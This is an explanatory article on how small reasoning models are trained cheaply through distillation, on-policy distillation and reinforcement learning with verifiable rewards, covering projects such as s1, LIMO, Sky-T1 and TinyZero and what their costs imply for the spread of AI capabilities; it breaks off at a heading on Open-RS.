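# Training small reasoning models for a few dollars: what the low-cost results show about the spread of AI capabilities

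## What is a small reasoning model, and which part of its training is cheap?

A small reasoning model is a language model, usually with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Since early 2025, researchers have reported raising such models' scores on competition mathematics with training runs that cost roughly $4 to $50. AI developers spend far more on their leading models, so these prices bear on capability diffusion, the spread of an ability from the few developers who first reach it to many others. However, the few dollars pay only for a last stage of training on an existing model, and other people have usually paid for the earlier work.

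### Tokens, parameters and the two stages of training

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A program uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The model's parameters are the numbers that determine this computation, and their trained values are its weights. Anyone can download and modify the weights of an open-weight model.

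Developers set those values in two stages. The first and most expensive is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model, on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The second stage, post-training, covers all training after that. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a reward makes the better ones more likely. Here, "base model" means the model from which a cheap run starts, even if that model has already had some post-training.

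A model's size determines what hardware is needed to train and run it. Developers usually train and run transformers, the standard design of language model, with 16- or 32-bit numbers (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*). At 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fill about 3 gigabytes and those of a 7-billion-parameter model about 14. Training takes several times more memory than running, because the usual method also stores a gradient, a high-precision copy and two running averages for each parameter, bringing the total to about 16 bytes per parameter. A data-centre graphics processor (GPU) such as Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so training the smaller model, at about 24 gigabytes, fits on one GPU, while training the larger, at about 112, needs at least two.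 The text being processed takes some additional memory.

Some of the best-known cheap results come from models that are only loosely "small". The s1 project of early 2025 trained a 32-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 worked solutions. By the same arithmetic, such a model needs 64 gigabytes of memory to load and about 512 to train in full, which is most of the memory of a server with eight GPUs. A university group can still rent such a server by the GPU-hour (one processor for one hour). By comparison, DeepSeek-V3-Base would need about 1.3 terabytes just to load, at two bytes per parameter.

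### Why written steps raise accuracy

The written steps for one problem make up a reasoning trace. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave a simple case. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more; how many does it have? Prompted with an example that showed only a bare answer, the model replied 27. Prompted with an example that showed its working, it produced a trace that ran, in substance:

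> There were 23 apples at first. After 20 were used for lunch, 23 − 20 = 3 were left. Then 6 more arrived, making 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9.

Eight worked examples in the prompt raised the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

Writing out intermediate steps may help because of how transformers compute. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and processes its input tokens in parallel within each layer, so the number of layers limits how many operations it can do in sequence before writing a token. Each token it writes becomes input for the next pass, which can continue the computation. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision that answers at once can solve only problems in a narrow class called AC⁰, roughly those that a very shallow circuit of logic gates can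 handle. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. They also trained transformers on tasks that seem to need sequential operations, such as repeated squaring. A few layers were enough when the models wrote out steps, but without them the models needed many layers or failed.

The number of steps matters too. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a chain of thought adds little power if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and considerably more if it grows in proportion to the input's length. Both papers concern what a transformer could compute with the right weights, and neither proves that training will find those weights.

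Two experiments by Wei and colleagues help separate the possible causes. In one, they prompted models to write a row of dots, as long as the equation needed, before answering. In the other, the models gave their answer first and their reasoning afterwards. In both, accuracy stayed close to what the models achieved without any reasoning. This fits the theory fairly well, because dots give a model extra passes but hold no intermediate results, and reasoning written after the answer cannot affect it. However, the models had not been trained to use dots, so the first experiment is a weaker test than it looks.

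In 2022, prompting small models to reason in steps did not help them. It lowered the GSM8K score of PaLM's 8-billion-parameter version from 4.9% to 4.1%, and Wei and colleagues found that smaller models wrote fluent traces that made no logical sense. Gains appeared only at around 100 billion parameters. Reasoning in steps seemed to be a result of size, until a change in training made it possible in models that fit on one GPU.

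### The tests that recur

Claims about cheap reasoning rest mostly on four tests.

| Test | Content | Questions | Weight of one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | American Invitational Mathematics Examination, for strong high-school students; answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 | 30 a year | 3.3 points |
| AMC23 | Problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, the round before the AIME | 40 | 2.5 points |
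| MATH-500 | Competition problems at five levels of difficulty | 500 | 0.2 points |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | 198 | 0.5 points |

The usual measure is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. Because a model's answers vary between attempts, careful testers average over many attempts. DeepSeek, for example, sampled 64 answers to each AIME question. The related measure pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek's R1 had a pass@1 of 79.8% and a pass@64 of 90.0%.

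At least three of the four tests have lost most of their use for comparing leading models. A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates strong models. The full MATH collection, from which MATH-500 is drawn, reached that point first. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) already described it as no longer effective for telling frontier models apart. On AIME 2025, two models score 100%, according to the tracking site There's An AI For That. GPQA Diamond took longer to saturate. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with doctorates score 65% and skilled non-experts 34%, even with web access, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3%. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls the test "clearly saturated", and the evaluation company Vals AI has stopped running it on new models (*GPQA Diamond*).

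Large developers give AMC23 less attention, but it is also close to its ceiling. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), a re-testing study, measured 91.5% on it for a model with only 7 billion parameters. The AIME, the shortest of the four, still has room to show differences among the smallest models, which is one reason reports of cheap training rely on it so heavily.

### How reasoning became a trained skill

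OpenAI announced its o1 model on 12 September 2024. The company used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to write out useful reasoning steps, whereas earlier work had mostly used prompts to get models to write such steps. On average, o1 solved 74% of AIME 2024 problems with a single attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each problem. Outsiders could use the model but had little to copy, because OpenAI showed users a summary instead of the raw reasoning traces, partly for competitive reasons.

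DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025, and DeepSeek published its method and weights. The company first trained a version called R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer and the steps are not graded. During training, R1-Zero's pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew longer and began to include checks and second attempts. R1 itself added rounds of fine-tuning, mainly to make the reasoning traces readable and the model more generally useful, and reached 79.8% on the same test. On 366 problems from 2024 competitions, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%.

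R1 has 671 billion parameters, too many for most people's hardware, so DeepSeek also released six smaller models. It made them by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. DeepSeek fine-tuned open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family, each on about 800,000 samples, of which roughly 600,000 were reasoning traces. The scores below are pass@1 percentages reported by DeepSeek, and the memory figures assume two bytes per parameter.

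| Distilled model | Memory for weights | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 3 GB | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 14 GB | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Llama 8B | 16 GB | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 28 GB | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 64 GB | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Llama 70B | 140 GB | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |

The smallest of these beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests, where GPT-4o scored 9.3% and 74.6% in DeepSeek's measurements, but fell well behind it on GPQA Diamond, where GPT-4o scored 49.9%. The small model, with 3 gigabytes of weights, had mainly gained skill at mathematics problems and much less of the scientific knowledge that GPQA also tests.

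DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could do as well without learning from a stronger one. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. The distilled model of the same size, which was trained on a stronger model's traces, cost less to train and scored 72.6%. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to its distilled models, although it expected large gains from doing so, and left that work to other researchers.

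Other teams quickly built on the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists several of the resulting models, including DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, with a reported 43.1% on AIME 2024, and Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, with a reported 69.8%.

*Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes reasoning models as a standard part of new releases by 2026. It gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family of July 2026, whose three sizes each offer about five or six settings for how much reasoning to do. Raschka uses "reasoning model" to mean a model that outputs a trace, and warns that the term does not imply that the model reasons as a person does.

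### What the few dollars pay for

Raschka's earlier article *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes one of the best-known cheap runs, in which a team applied reinforcement learning to a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that had already been trained by distillation. The run used 7,000 examples and $42 of computing. The team reported a higher score on AIME 2024 than the 44.6% OpenAI had reported for o1-preview, the early version of o1.

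The low-cost training built on earlier work by Alibaba and DeepSeek. Alibaba had pretrained the Qwen model, in a version specialised for mathematics. DeepSeek had pretrained its own far larger model and then used 147,000 GPU-hours to turn it into R1. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $294,000, excluding the base model, while $42 rents one GPU for 21 hours. DeepSeek had then fine-tuned the Qwen model on R1's samples, about 4.3 billion tokens of text, going through them two or three times.

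*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* reports that the Qwen mathematics model scores 11.3% on AIME 2024 and DeepSeek's distilled version of it scores 28.7%. The $42 run started from the distilled version, which could already solve more than a quarter of the problems and wrote long traces. The $42 is a fair estimate of the cost of the last training step, but a poor guide to the cost of making a reasoning model from scratch.

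A published recipe is only part of what has to spread for others to gain a capability. Anyone with a few rented GPUs can repeat the final stage of training, but the result depends heavily on which weights someone else has released. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) provides a rough check by fine-tuning ordinary Qwen models of several sizes on the 1,000 worked solutions from the s1 project. On the 30-question AIME, the 1.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter models each scored 6.7% (two correct answers), the 7-billion model 10% (three) and the 14-billion model 23.3% (seven). DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 40% (twelve) in the same comparison. With so few questions, the smaller gaps mean little. The gap between two and twelve correct answers is harder to attribute to chance, and those two models are the same size but had different earlier training.

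## How can a model learn to reason from a thousand worked solutions?

DeepSeek made its six small reasoning models by distillation, using about 800,000 samples for each. In early 2025, several academic groups tried the same method with far fewer examples, in one case about 800. The stronger model in such a run is the teacher, the model in training is the student, and the basic procedure has four steps:

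1. Collect questions, usually mathematics problems with known answers.
2. Have the teacher write a reasoning trace and an answer for each question.
3. Remove examples that are faulty, too easy or too similar to others.
4. Fine-tune the student to predict every next token of the remaining traces.

Step 4 is supervised fine-tuning. It has the same objective as pretraining but uses much less text. For a question x and a trace with tokens y₁ to y_T, the training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce

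> L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's token. If the teacher wrote "Wait" at a point where the student gave that word a probability of 1%, the token adds 4.6 to the sum. A token to which the student already gave 90% adds only 0.1. Training therefore changes the student most where the teacher's text was least expected. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, looked at which tokens became more or less likely after fine-tuning on long traces. The largest shifts were mostly in words of style, such as "wait", "But" and "Let".

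### How the s1 team chose its examples

The best-known small dataset is from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The team collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources. About half came from NuminaMATH, a collection of mathematics problems from websites, and the rest included science olympiads, AIME papers from 1983 to 2021, and law and logic questions from standardised tests. The team also added 182 questions from Stanford's doctoral qualifying exams in statistics and 23 brain-teasers like those trading firms use in interviews. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental wrote a trace and an answer for each question. After checking for overlap with the test questions, the team cut the collection in stages.

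| Criterion | What the team did | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Dropped questions for which the call to Gemini or another API had failed | 54,116 |
| Quality | Dropped badly formatted examples, such as those referring to missing images | 51,581 |
| Difficulty | Dropped questions that either of two Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, could solve | 24,496 |
| Diversity | Picked a subject at random, then a question within it, favouring long traces | 1,000 |

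The final thousand questions cover 50 subjects. The team took 384 of them directly from sources it considered good enough to need no further filtering. The student model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, was also the larger of the two Qwen models in the difficulty filter, so most of the examples were worked solutions to problems it had failed to solve. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge that this may have tailored the selection to their own set-up.

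Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors, or about 7 GPU-hours. That would cost $14 at the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for R1, though published figures for the cost of s1 differ. The table gives the percentage scores before and after training, the effect of budget forcing (a way of controlling how long the model reasons), and the scores of DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size.

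| Test | Before training | After training | With budget forcing | DeepSeek's distilled 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 84.0 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 56.6 | 59.6 | 62.1 |

On the AIME, the student went from 8 correct answers out of 30 to 15, and to 17 with budget forcing.

### How much the selection mattered

Muennighoff and colleagues tested their three criteria by training the same student on other subsets of their data. They capped reasoning at around 30,000 tokens in these runs, so the scores for the chosen thousand differ slightly from those above.

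| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| 1,000 with the longest traces | 33.3 | 90.4 | 59.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Models trained on the simpler selections scored 13 to 23 points lower on the AIME. The paper's introduction puts the loss at around 30%, which makes sense only as a relative figure, since the average loss was 18 points. The student trained on the set spread evenly over subjects did worst, scoring 26.7%, the same as before training.

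However, nearly all the evidence for careful selection comes from the 30 AIME questions. On MATH-500, models trained on the other subsets scored at most 2.6 points lower than the model trained on the chosen thousand, and on GPQA Diamond, training on the longest traces gave a slightly higher score. The AIME margins are also uncertain. The 95% interval for the loss from random selection runs from 3 to 27 points, and the interval for the loss from selecting the longest traces extends down to zero.

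The same caution applies to the finding that more data added little. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 GPU-hours, 56 times as many as the small run, and the resulting model answered one more AIME question correctly. The interval for that difference ranges from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 20. The experiment shows that training on the thousand examples achieved a lot for very little compute, but it cannot rule out a substantial benefit from the rest.

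### Budget forcing

Budget forcing raised the scores further without more training. A reasoning model ends its trace with a special token before it answers, and budget forcing controls when that token appears. To shorten the reasoning, the program that runs the model inserts the token early, followed by "Final Answer:". To lengthen it, the program blocks the token and adds the word "Wait" to the trace, and the model continues. In the paper's example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to stop. After the added "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and finds three.

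Blocking the end token twice raised s1's AIME score from 50.0% to 53.3%. More repetitions raised it to 56.7%, with an average of about 7,300 reasoning tokens per problem, but the score had levelled off by the sixth. If the program blocks the token too often, the model falls into repetitive loops. The context window, the maximum length of text the model can process, also limits how long it can reason. There is limited evidence for the well-known choice of "Wait" as the added word. With "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no added word, the score stayed at 50.0%, one question lower than with "Wait".

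Longer reasoning is not always more accurate. In another experiment, Muennighoff and colleagues sampled answers until one was shorter than a set limit, and accuracy fell as they raised the limit. They suggest that the model tends to produce short traces when it finds the right approach at once, while long traces often contain mistakes and backtracking. Budget forcing gives the model another chance to find such mistakes, which helps only if it can recognise them.

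### Other teachers and larger datasets

Shortly before s1, the NovaSky team at the University of California, Berkeley published a similar run, *Sky-T1*. It used about 17,000 examples, with Alibaba's open-weight QwQ-32B-Preview as the teacher. The team discarded every trace with a wrong answer, checking mathematics against known solutions and running code against tests. It then used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the traces in a tidier format. Training took 19 hours on eight H100s and cost about $450 by the team's estimate.

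The mix of subjects affected the result. An early version trained on only 3,000 to 4,000 math problems scored 43.3% on AIME 2024. The score fell to 36.7% when NovaSky added programming examples, and returned to 43.3% only after the team added harder problems of both kinds. The roughly 13,000 additional examples improved the model's programming but not its AIME score.

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) went furthest in selecting examples. Its dataset had 817 in the first version and has 800 in the July 2025 revision. The team started with tens of millions of problems and removed those that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model solved within four attempts. DeepSeek's distilled 32B model then tried each remaining problem 32 times, and the team kept the 2,125 that it solved one to three times. Three teacher models wrote solutions. The team used a simple formula to rank these by length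 and by how often they used words for checking ("verify"), exploring ("perhaps") and connecting steps ("therefore"), and kept the top 800 as the training set. The training was small, but selecting the examples took a great many attempts by other models.

The next table compares these projects. The first three started from the same student model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Bespoke-32B is another open model from early 2025, and its score comes from the s1 paper.

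| Model | Examples | Teacher | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 16.7 | 43.3 |
| s1, without budget forcing | 1,000 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 26.7 | 50.0 |
| LIMO | 800 | R1, its distilled 32B model and QwQ-32B | 16.5 | 63.3 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | R1 | – | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek's distilled 32B model | 800,000 | R1 | – | 72.6 |

The three teams tested the same untrained model and got scores of 16.5%, 16.7% and 26.7%. The highest and lowest scores differ by about three questions, so a difference of that size between the final scores could come from testing alone.

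The teacher seems to matter at least as much as the number of examples. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B used equally large datasets, but Sky-T1 learned from QwQ-32B-Preview, which scores 50.0% on AIME 2024, and Bespoke-32B learned from R1, which scores 79.8%. Bespoke-32B finished 20 points ahead. No student in the table outscored its best teacher, though s1 with budget forcing came within about one question of Gemini's 60.0%. DeepSeek's distilled model had a better teacher than s1 as well as 800 times as many examples, so it is hard to say how much of its advantage comes from quantity. LIMO shows the effect of quantity more clearly because it varies the size of the dataset and keeps the recipe the same. Its student scored 57.5% with 400 examples, 63.3% with 800, and 69.6% with 2,000, which is about one question short of DeepSeek's model. Ye and colleagues describe this as an early plateau, though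 the gain from 800 to 2,000 examples was slightly larger than the gain from 400 to 800.

Ye and colleagues also tested which traces help. When they trained the student on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions from NuminaMath, its score fell from 16.5% to 6.5%. Those solutions are correct and step-by-step, but they lack the long exploration and checking of a reasoning model's trace. After training on 114,000 traces written by R1, the student scored 50.2%, which Ye and colleagues take as evidence that selection matters more than quantity. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) found the opposite when it compared LIMO's data with R1 traces from the same source. Its 32-billion-parameter student averaged 61.6% over four tests after training on LIMO's data and 68.8% after training on the R1 traces, which were supposedly of lower quality. Long traces from a strong teacher clearly help a student of this size, but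 the evidence that elaborate selection among them helps is much weaker.

The method's success also depends on the base model. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned an older Qwen model with the same architecture and 32 billion parameters as its successor, but with less and lower-quality mathematics in its pretraining data. It reached only 9.2% after training on the same 800 examples that took its successor to 63.3%. They conclude that a few examples can draw out reasoning only if the model has already gained the necessary knowledge in pretraining. Muennighoff and colleagues offer much the same explanation for s1.

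### When small students fail to learn from long traces

All these successes used student models with 32 billion parameters. Trained on LIMO's 800 examples, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 2.5% on AIME 2024, and a 72-billion-parameter one scored 68.3%. NovaSky's models with 7 and 14 billion parameters improved only modestly and often repeated themselves.

Li, Yue and colleagues tested whether the length of the traces caused the problem. They trained student models of different sizes on the same 7,500 problems, using either long traces from a reasoning model or short solutions from an ordinary one. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

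| Qwen2.5 student | Trained on long traces | Trained on short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Long traces began to help somewhere between 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama models showed a similar pattern. Training on one long trace for every four short solutions raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score to 45.9, higher than training on either kind alone. The gap was also smaller for student models already specialised in mathematics, which suggests that missing knowledge is part of the problem.

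Training on long traces can make very small students worse. *Through the Valley* (2025) reports that the accuracy of Google's 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model fell to about a quarter of its starting level after training on 8,000 long traces, while its answers became much longer. The student probably picks up the wordiness of the traces before it learns the reasoning. All the models in that study recovered when trained on more examples, and the larger ones recovered faster.

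Shorter traces do not fully solve the problem either. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained three students of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They made the teachers by blending the weights of reasoning models and short-answer models, so that the teachers' solutions ranged from long traces to brief answers. Students trained on shorter solutions were more accurate, mostly because they no longer ran out of space before finishing. But in 41 of 54 settings, including most of those with the briefest teacher, the students scored lower than they had before this training. The result applies to small datasets, since each group of teachers supplied at most 2,261 training problems, all solved correctly by every teacher in the group.

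A small student model can learn from long traces, as DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model did, but that model was already specialised in mathematics and was trained on 800,000 samples. A thousand examples can be enough for a large student, but a small one seems to need far more, so the cheapest recipe works worst on small models, which cost the least to run.

### Letting the teacher grade the student's attempts

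Supervised distillation has a weakness that grows with the length of the trace. The student trains on text that the teacher wrote, but when it solves a problem it has to continue its own text. If it makes an early mistake of a kind the teacher never makes, it is in a situation that its training did not cover, and more mistakes tend to follow. On-policy distillation deals with this by training the student on its own attempts. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) explains the method. The student writes a solution, the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point, and the reward for the token is

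> Aₜ = log p_teacher(yₜ) − log p_student(yₜ)

Suppose the student chose a token that it had given a probability of 50%, and the teacher gives that token 5%. The reward is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes that choice less likely. On average the reward reaches zero when the two models' predictions match. In one of the company's examples, a student treats a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic and fails to account for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalise the words that started the wrong line of thought, but the wrong final answer gets almost no penalty because it follows naturally from those words. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward would have given the whole attempt a single score.

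The detailed feedback saves a lot of computing. These figures are for Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters, and the GPU-hours cover only the last stage of training.

| Last stage of training | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (Alibaba's Qwen team) | 55.0 | 67.6 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation (Qwen team) | 55.0 | 74.4 | 1,800 |
| On-policy distillation (Wu and colleagues) | 63.7 | 68.5 | 120 |
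| Lightning OPD (Wu and colleagues) | 63.7 | 69.9 | 30 |

The last two rows come from *Lightning OPD* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026). The standard method keeps the teacher running on its own processors throughout training. Wu and colleagues instead had the fine-tuned student write its attempts in advance, ran the teacher over them once and stored the teacher's probabilities. This worked only if the same teacher had written the traces for the earlier fine-tuning.

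At $2 per GPU-hour, 30 hours cost $60, but that pays for only the last six points, because every run in the table began with a student that had already learned from a teacher's traces. In Thinking Machines Lab's own replication, fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts brought a student to 60% on AIME 2024 and took about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, including writing the traces. On-policy distillation then brought it to 70% with about 1.7 × 10²⁰, roughly a seventh as many. The company estimates a saving of 9 to 30 times over further fine-tuning on about 2 million prompts, a run whose result it extrapolated.

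On-policy distillation also requires more access to the teacher. Supervised distillation needs only text, so it can use any model whose traces users can see. The standard form of on-policy distillation needs the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote, which usually means using an open-weight teacher. On-policy distillation is also limited in what it can teach. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), a student learned to carry out a chain of table look-ups in the right format but filled in wrong numbers, such as 0135 for 8135. The teacher can only score what the student writes, so a student that never writes the right number is never rewarded for it. Fine-tuning on the teacher's own text did teach the student the missing numbers.

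### Why a stronger teacher can make a student worse

In supervised distillation to large students, better teachers generally gave better results, but on-policy distillation is less predictable. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model as the student. The student gained little from the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, which scores much higher but was trained on the same data. It gained far more from Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, the same 7-billion-parameter model after additional reinforcement learning. They conclude that the teacher must have learned something the student's training did not include, and that it must reason similarly enough to the student for its grades to be useful. They also found that the teacher's grades become less reliable further into a long trace, which is a problem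 for a method meant to improve long reasoning. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) describes a related failure in both mathematics and programming, in which training stalls while the student still differs substantially from the teacher.

*Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, 2026) found that a weaker teacher can train a student better than stronger ones. The student, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, scored 7.1 out of 100 on 172 difficult programming problems. Ma tried three teachers. Two were newer Qwen models that scored 35.0 and 30.4, and the third was a copy of the student that had reached 14.7 through reinforcement learning. After ten updates, the students of the two stronger teachers scored below 4, and their typical reasoning had shrunk from about 57,000 tokens to fewer than 4,000. The student of the improved copy rose to 13.6. Before training,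 this copy had assigned the highest average probability to the student's own reasoning, and Ma proposes using that measure to choose a teacher. A test on mathematics with other models gave the same ordering. In both tests the better teacher was derived from the student, so we don't yet know whether an unrelated model that assigned equally high probabilities would teach as well.

A teacher of this kind has to be trained first. In Ma's experiment, the reinforcement learning that produced the improved copy took about 1,243 GPU-hours, while the distillation took about 57.

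## How is reinforcement learning done for five to fifty dollars?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs only problems with known answers and a program that can check the model's replies, whereas distillation needs a better model to learn from. RLVR usually costs more than distillation, as it did in Ma's experiment, because the model has to write many answers during training and learns little from each. Even so, four projects between January 2025 and November 2026 trained small models this way for $4.71 to $42 a run. They had their models write relatively few answers, and the last two also reduced the memory that training needs.

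### The training loop

Each update of the weights takes four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each problem in a small batch. It picks tokens partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each reply and compares it with the known one. A correct reply earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
3. The training program compares each reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same problem.
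4. It adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The updated model then writes answers to the next batch. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, does the comparison in step 3 with a short formula. In the version given by Dang and Ngo (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, the model writes G answers to a problem, these earn rewards r₁ to r_G, and the "advantage" of answer i is

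> Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r₁, …, r_G) / (standard deviation of r₁, …, r_G)

If the model writes six answers and two are correct, the mean reward is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.47. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.33) / 0.47, or about +1.41, and each wrong one has about −0.71. The six advantages add up to zero, and the rarer outcome always has the advantage that is larger in absolute value.

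| Correct answers out of six | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.24 | −0.45 |
| 2 | +1.41 | −0.71 |
| 3 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 4 | +0.71 | −1.41 |
| 5 | +0.45 | −2.24 |
| 6 | 0 | – |

In step 4, the training program changes the weights to increase

> J = average over i of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the current weights, divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, raising a correct answer's probability more than 20% above what it was when the model wrote it brings no further gain. D measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and β sets the penalty for moving. The clipping and the penalty stop a few lucky guesses from changing the model too much.

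Every token of an answer gets the same advantage, so if a correct answer includes a pointless detour, training makes the detour more likely too. This effect mostly cancels out over many answers, because useful steps turn up more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, while irrelevant features turn up in both.

Comparing answers within a group also saves memory. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model called a critic to estimate the expected reward, and the critic is typically as large as the model being trained. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

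### Problems that teach the model nothing

When all six answers are correct, or all six are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The processors have spent their time writing six answers, and the model has learned nothing from them. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of six contains both correct and wrong answers is

> 1 − p⁶ − (1 − p)⁶

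This is 97% for a problem that the model solves half the time, but only 6% for one that it solves once in a hundred attempts. A cheap run therefore needs problems that are moderately difficult for the model being trained. It also needs a base model that already succeeds fairly often, because a small budget does not cover the many attempts needed to get rare successes. DeepSeek had the budget for many more attempts with R1-Zero, which wrote about 5.3 million answers during training. The runs described below used between about 13,000 and 64,000 where the number is known.

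### TinyZero: an arithmetic game for $30

The first of the four projects, *TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in January 2025, the same month as R1. It applied the method behind R1-Zero to multiplication and to Countdown, a number game from a television show. The model gets a few numbers and a target and has to reach the target with basic arithmetic. Given 3, 28 and 67 and the target 17, for example, it could answer 3 × 28 − 67. The game suits RLVR well because a program can check any solution by calculating the result and confirming that the model used the right numbers. A program can also generate new puzzles at no cost.

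The base model, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, had only been pretrained, with no distillation from a reasoning model. Trained on two GPUs for under $30, it learned to try combinations, check them and try others. Pan and colleagues report that Qwen's 0.5-billion-parameter model failed to learn to reason under the same training. They do not explain why, but part of the reason may be that a model that hardly ever finds a solution gets hardly any mixed groups. The TinyZero run was RLVR, but its software included a critic, so it did not save memory as GRPO does.

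The project reproduced R1-Zero's training method on two narrow tasks and gave no scores on the AIME or any other general test. It showed that a small model could learn to check and search through rewards, without any example traces to copy. Press coverage overstated the result. The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* described it as a claim to have replicated R1.

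### Open-RS: competition mathematics for $42

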